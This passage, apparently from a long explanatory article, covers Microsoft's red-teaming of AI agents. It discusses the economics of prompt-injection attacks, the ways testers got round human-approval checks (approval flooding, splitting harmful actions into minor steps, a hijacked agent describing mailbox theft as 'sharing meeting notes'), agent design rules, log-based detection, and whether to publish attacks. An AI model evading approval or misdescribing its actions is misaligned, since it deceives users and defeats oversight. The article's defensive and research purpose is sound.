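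Attackers can also share what works. If someone needs 500 attempts to find a successful email, and it then works on half of 1,000 other assistants, the 1,500 attempts produce 501 successes at about 3c per success. Companies can limit this by blocking known attacks quickly. LLMail-Inject's organisers did so in the second phase with a filter that recognised paraphrases of earlier attacks.

Attackers may also switch to another weakness. If a defence raises the cost of stealing a mailbox by prompt injection from 10c to 100c, but tricking an employee into revealing a password costs 15c, then stealing the mailbox still costs only 15c. This is another reason to test whole products, because a team that measures only p for one attack will overestimate what its defence has achieved.

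A defender can try to raise c as well as lower p. Failed attempts carried no penalty in the contest, but a real service can slow down or block accounts that repeatedly fail. This works better against jailbreaks, for which the attacker usually needs an account, than against emails containing injected instructions, which anyone can send from a new address. Laws can add the risk of prison. These measures are unlikely to deter a state that is determined to get into a particular mailbox.

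Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that layers of defence will largely bring prompt injection under control, as they have with buffer overflows, memory errors that plagued software in the early 2000s. That seems plausible for attacks that permissions can block, but less likely for attacks that only a detector guards against, since searching for a way past the detector keeps getting easier.

### Rules for building agents

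Fixing products one at a time is slow, so the red team also turns its findings into design rules for new agents. The rules Microsoft published in June 2026 follow closely from the failures in its year of tests.

Testers got around human approval more consistently than any other control. Some sent users so many requests that the users approved them without reading. Others split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need approval, or exploited the model's control over when approval was requested. Microsoft now recommends that ordinary software, not the model, determine when approval is necessary, and that actions that are hard to undo face stricter checks. The approval message should also describe what the agent's tools are about to do, because a hijacked agent could describe the theft of a mailbox as "sharing meeting notes".

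Under other rules, developers should list every component an agent uses, including the plain-English descriptions of its tools, and treat a changed description like changed code. Agents should prove their identity cryptographically, so that an agent cannot get access to the payroll by claiming to work for the finance director. Developers should also record where each piece of information came from and limit how much outside content can influence a session, to stop false information from building up over a long task.

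Microsoft says these measures cost much less to add at the start than after release. More than 3,000 of its engineers have attended workshops on threat modelling for agents. The company has not published tests of how much the rules reduce successful attacks. The rule about approval messages looks especially easy to test by showing users both kinds of message and counting the harmful actions they approve.

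### When an attack reaches customers

Some attacks will get past the red team and the defences. In 2025 Microsoft wrote incident response playbooks on 13 topics so that security, product and legal staff follow the same process, which they rehearse in exercises. Microsoft has also built a system that searches Microsoft 365 Copilot's logs for signs of prompt injection, poisoned memories and jailbreaks spread over several turns. The system can search old logs as well as new ones, so Microsoft can check for earlier uses of a newly discovered attack.

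The flaw that let people use Copilot to open files without a trace in customers' audit logs tested this preparation. Investigators would normally have checked those logs for signs that anyone had exploited the flaw, but finding none would have meant very little, since the logs could miss the activity. A separate internal system had recorded it, and Microsoft analysed more than 90 million log entries before concluding that there was no evidence of harm to customers.

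Outside reports also show the red team where to look next. In 2025 the response centre received notably more reports of prompt injection in coding assistants, and saw more injections hidden in audio, images and QR codes. Microsoft used such cases to adjust its filters.

### Whether to publish attacks

Microsoft publishes many of its attacks and much of its attack software. Critics can reasonably object that criminals read the same papers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that PyRIT, which can jailbreak a model automatically, could be misused, and they compare powerful tools to a broom that can sweep a floor or hit someone over the head.

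Abdelnabi and colleagues' own data support the objection. They released the contest's 208,095 distinct prompts, and attacks from the contest succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o and about 23% on GPT-5, which were not used in the contest. They also had a language model summarise the successful techniques and write 500 new attacks. Without feedback or revision, 90 of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. Someone with little skill could presumably generate attacks this way.

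The argument for publishing attacks is that defenders otherwise trust defences that do not work. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had let through fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier tests, but it failed against 32% of those from the contest. Nasr and colleagues admit that criminals could misuse their methods, but think withholding them would be more dangerous because companies would keep deploying defences that only look strong. Criminals can also test an attack on a product themselves, while a customer choosing a defence may have only published tests to rely on.

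In conventional security, researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing their findings, as Cato did with ReLeak. That works less well for a weakness in models themselves, such as prompt injection, because waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing.

Researchers can choose what to release. In 2024 Microsoft described a new family of jailbreaks and ways to defend against them. Abdelnabi and colleagues published their prompts and the verdicts of Microsoft's classifier, which lets other researchers check the results. They withheld the classifier itself, so attackers cannot practise attacks on a private copy.

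On balance, publishing the types of attack, the success rates and the defences seems right, because simple attacks already circulate on forums and false confidence in a defence can affect every customer who buys it. The case for publishing ready-made attacks on products that are still vulnerable is weaker, because they save a criminal the 500 attempts and give a defender little useful information beyond a description and a success rate.
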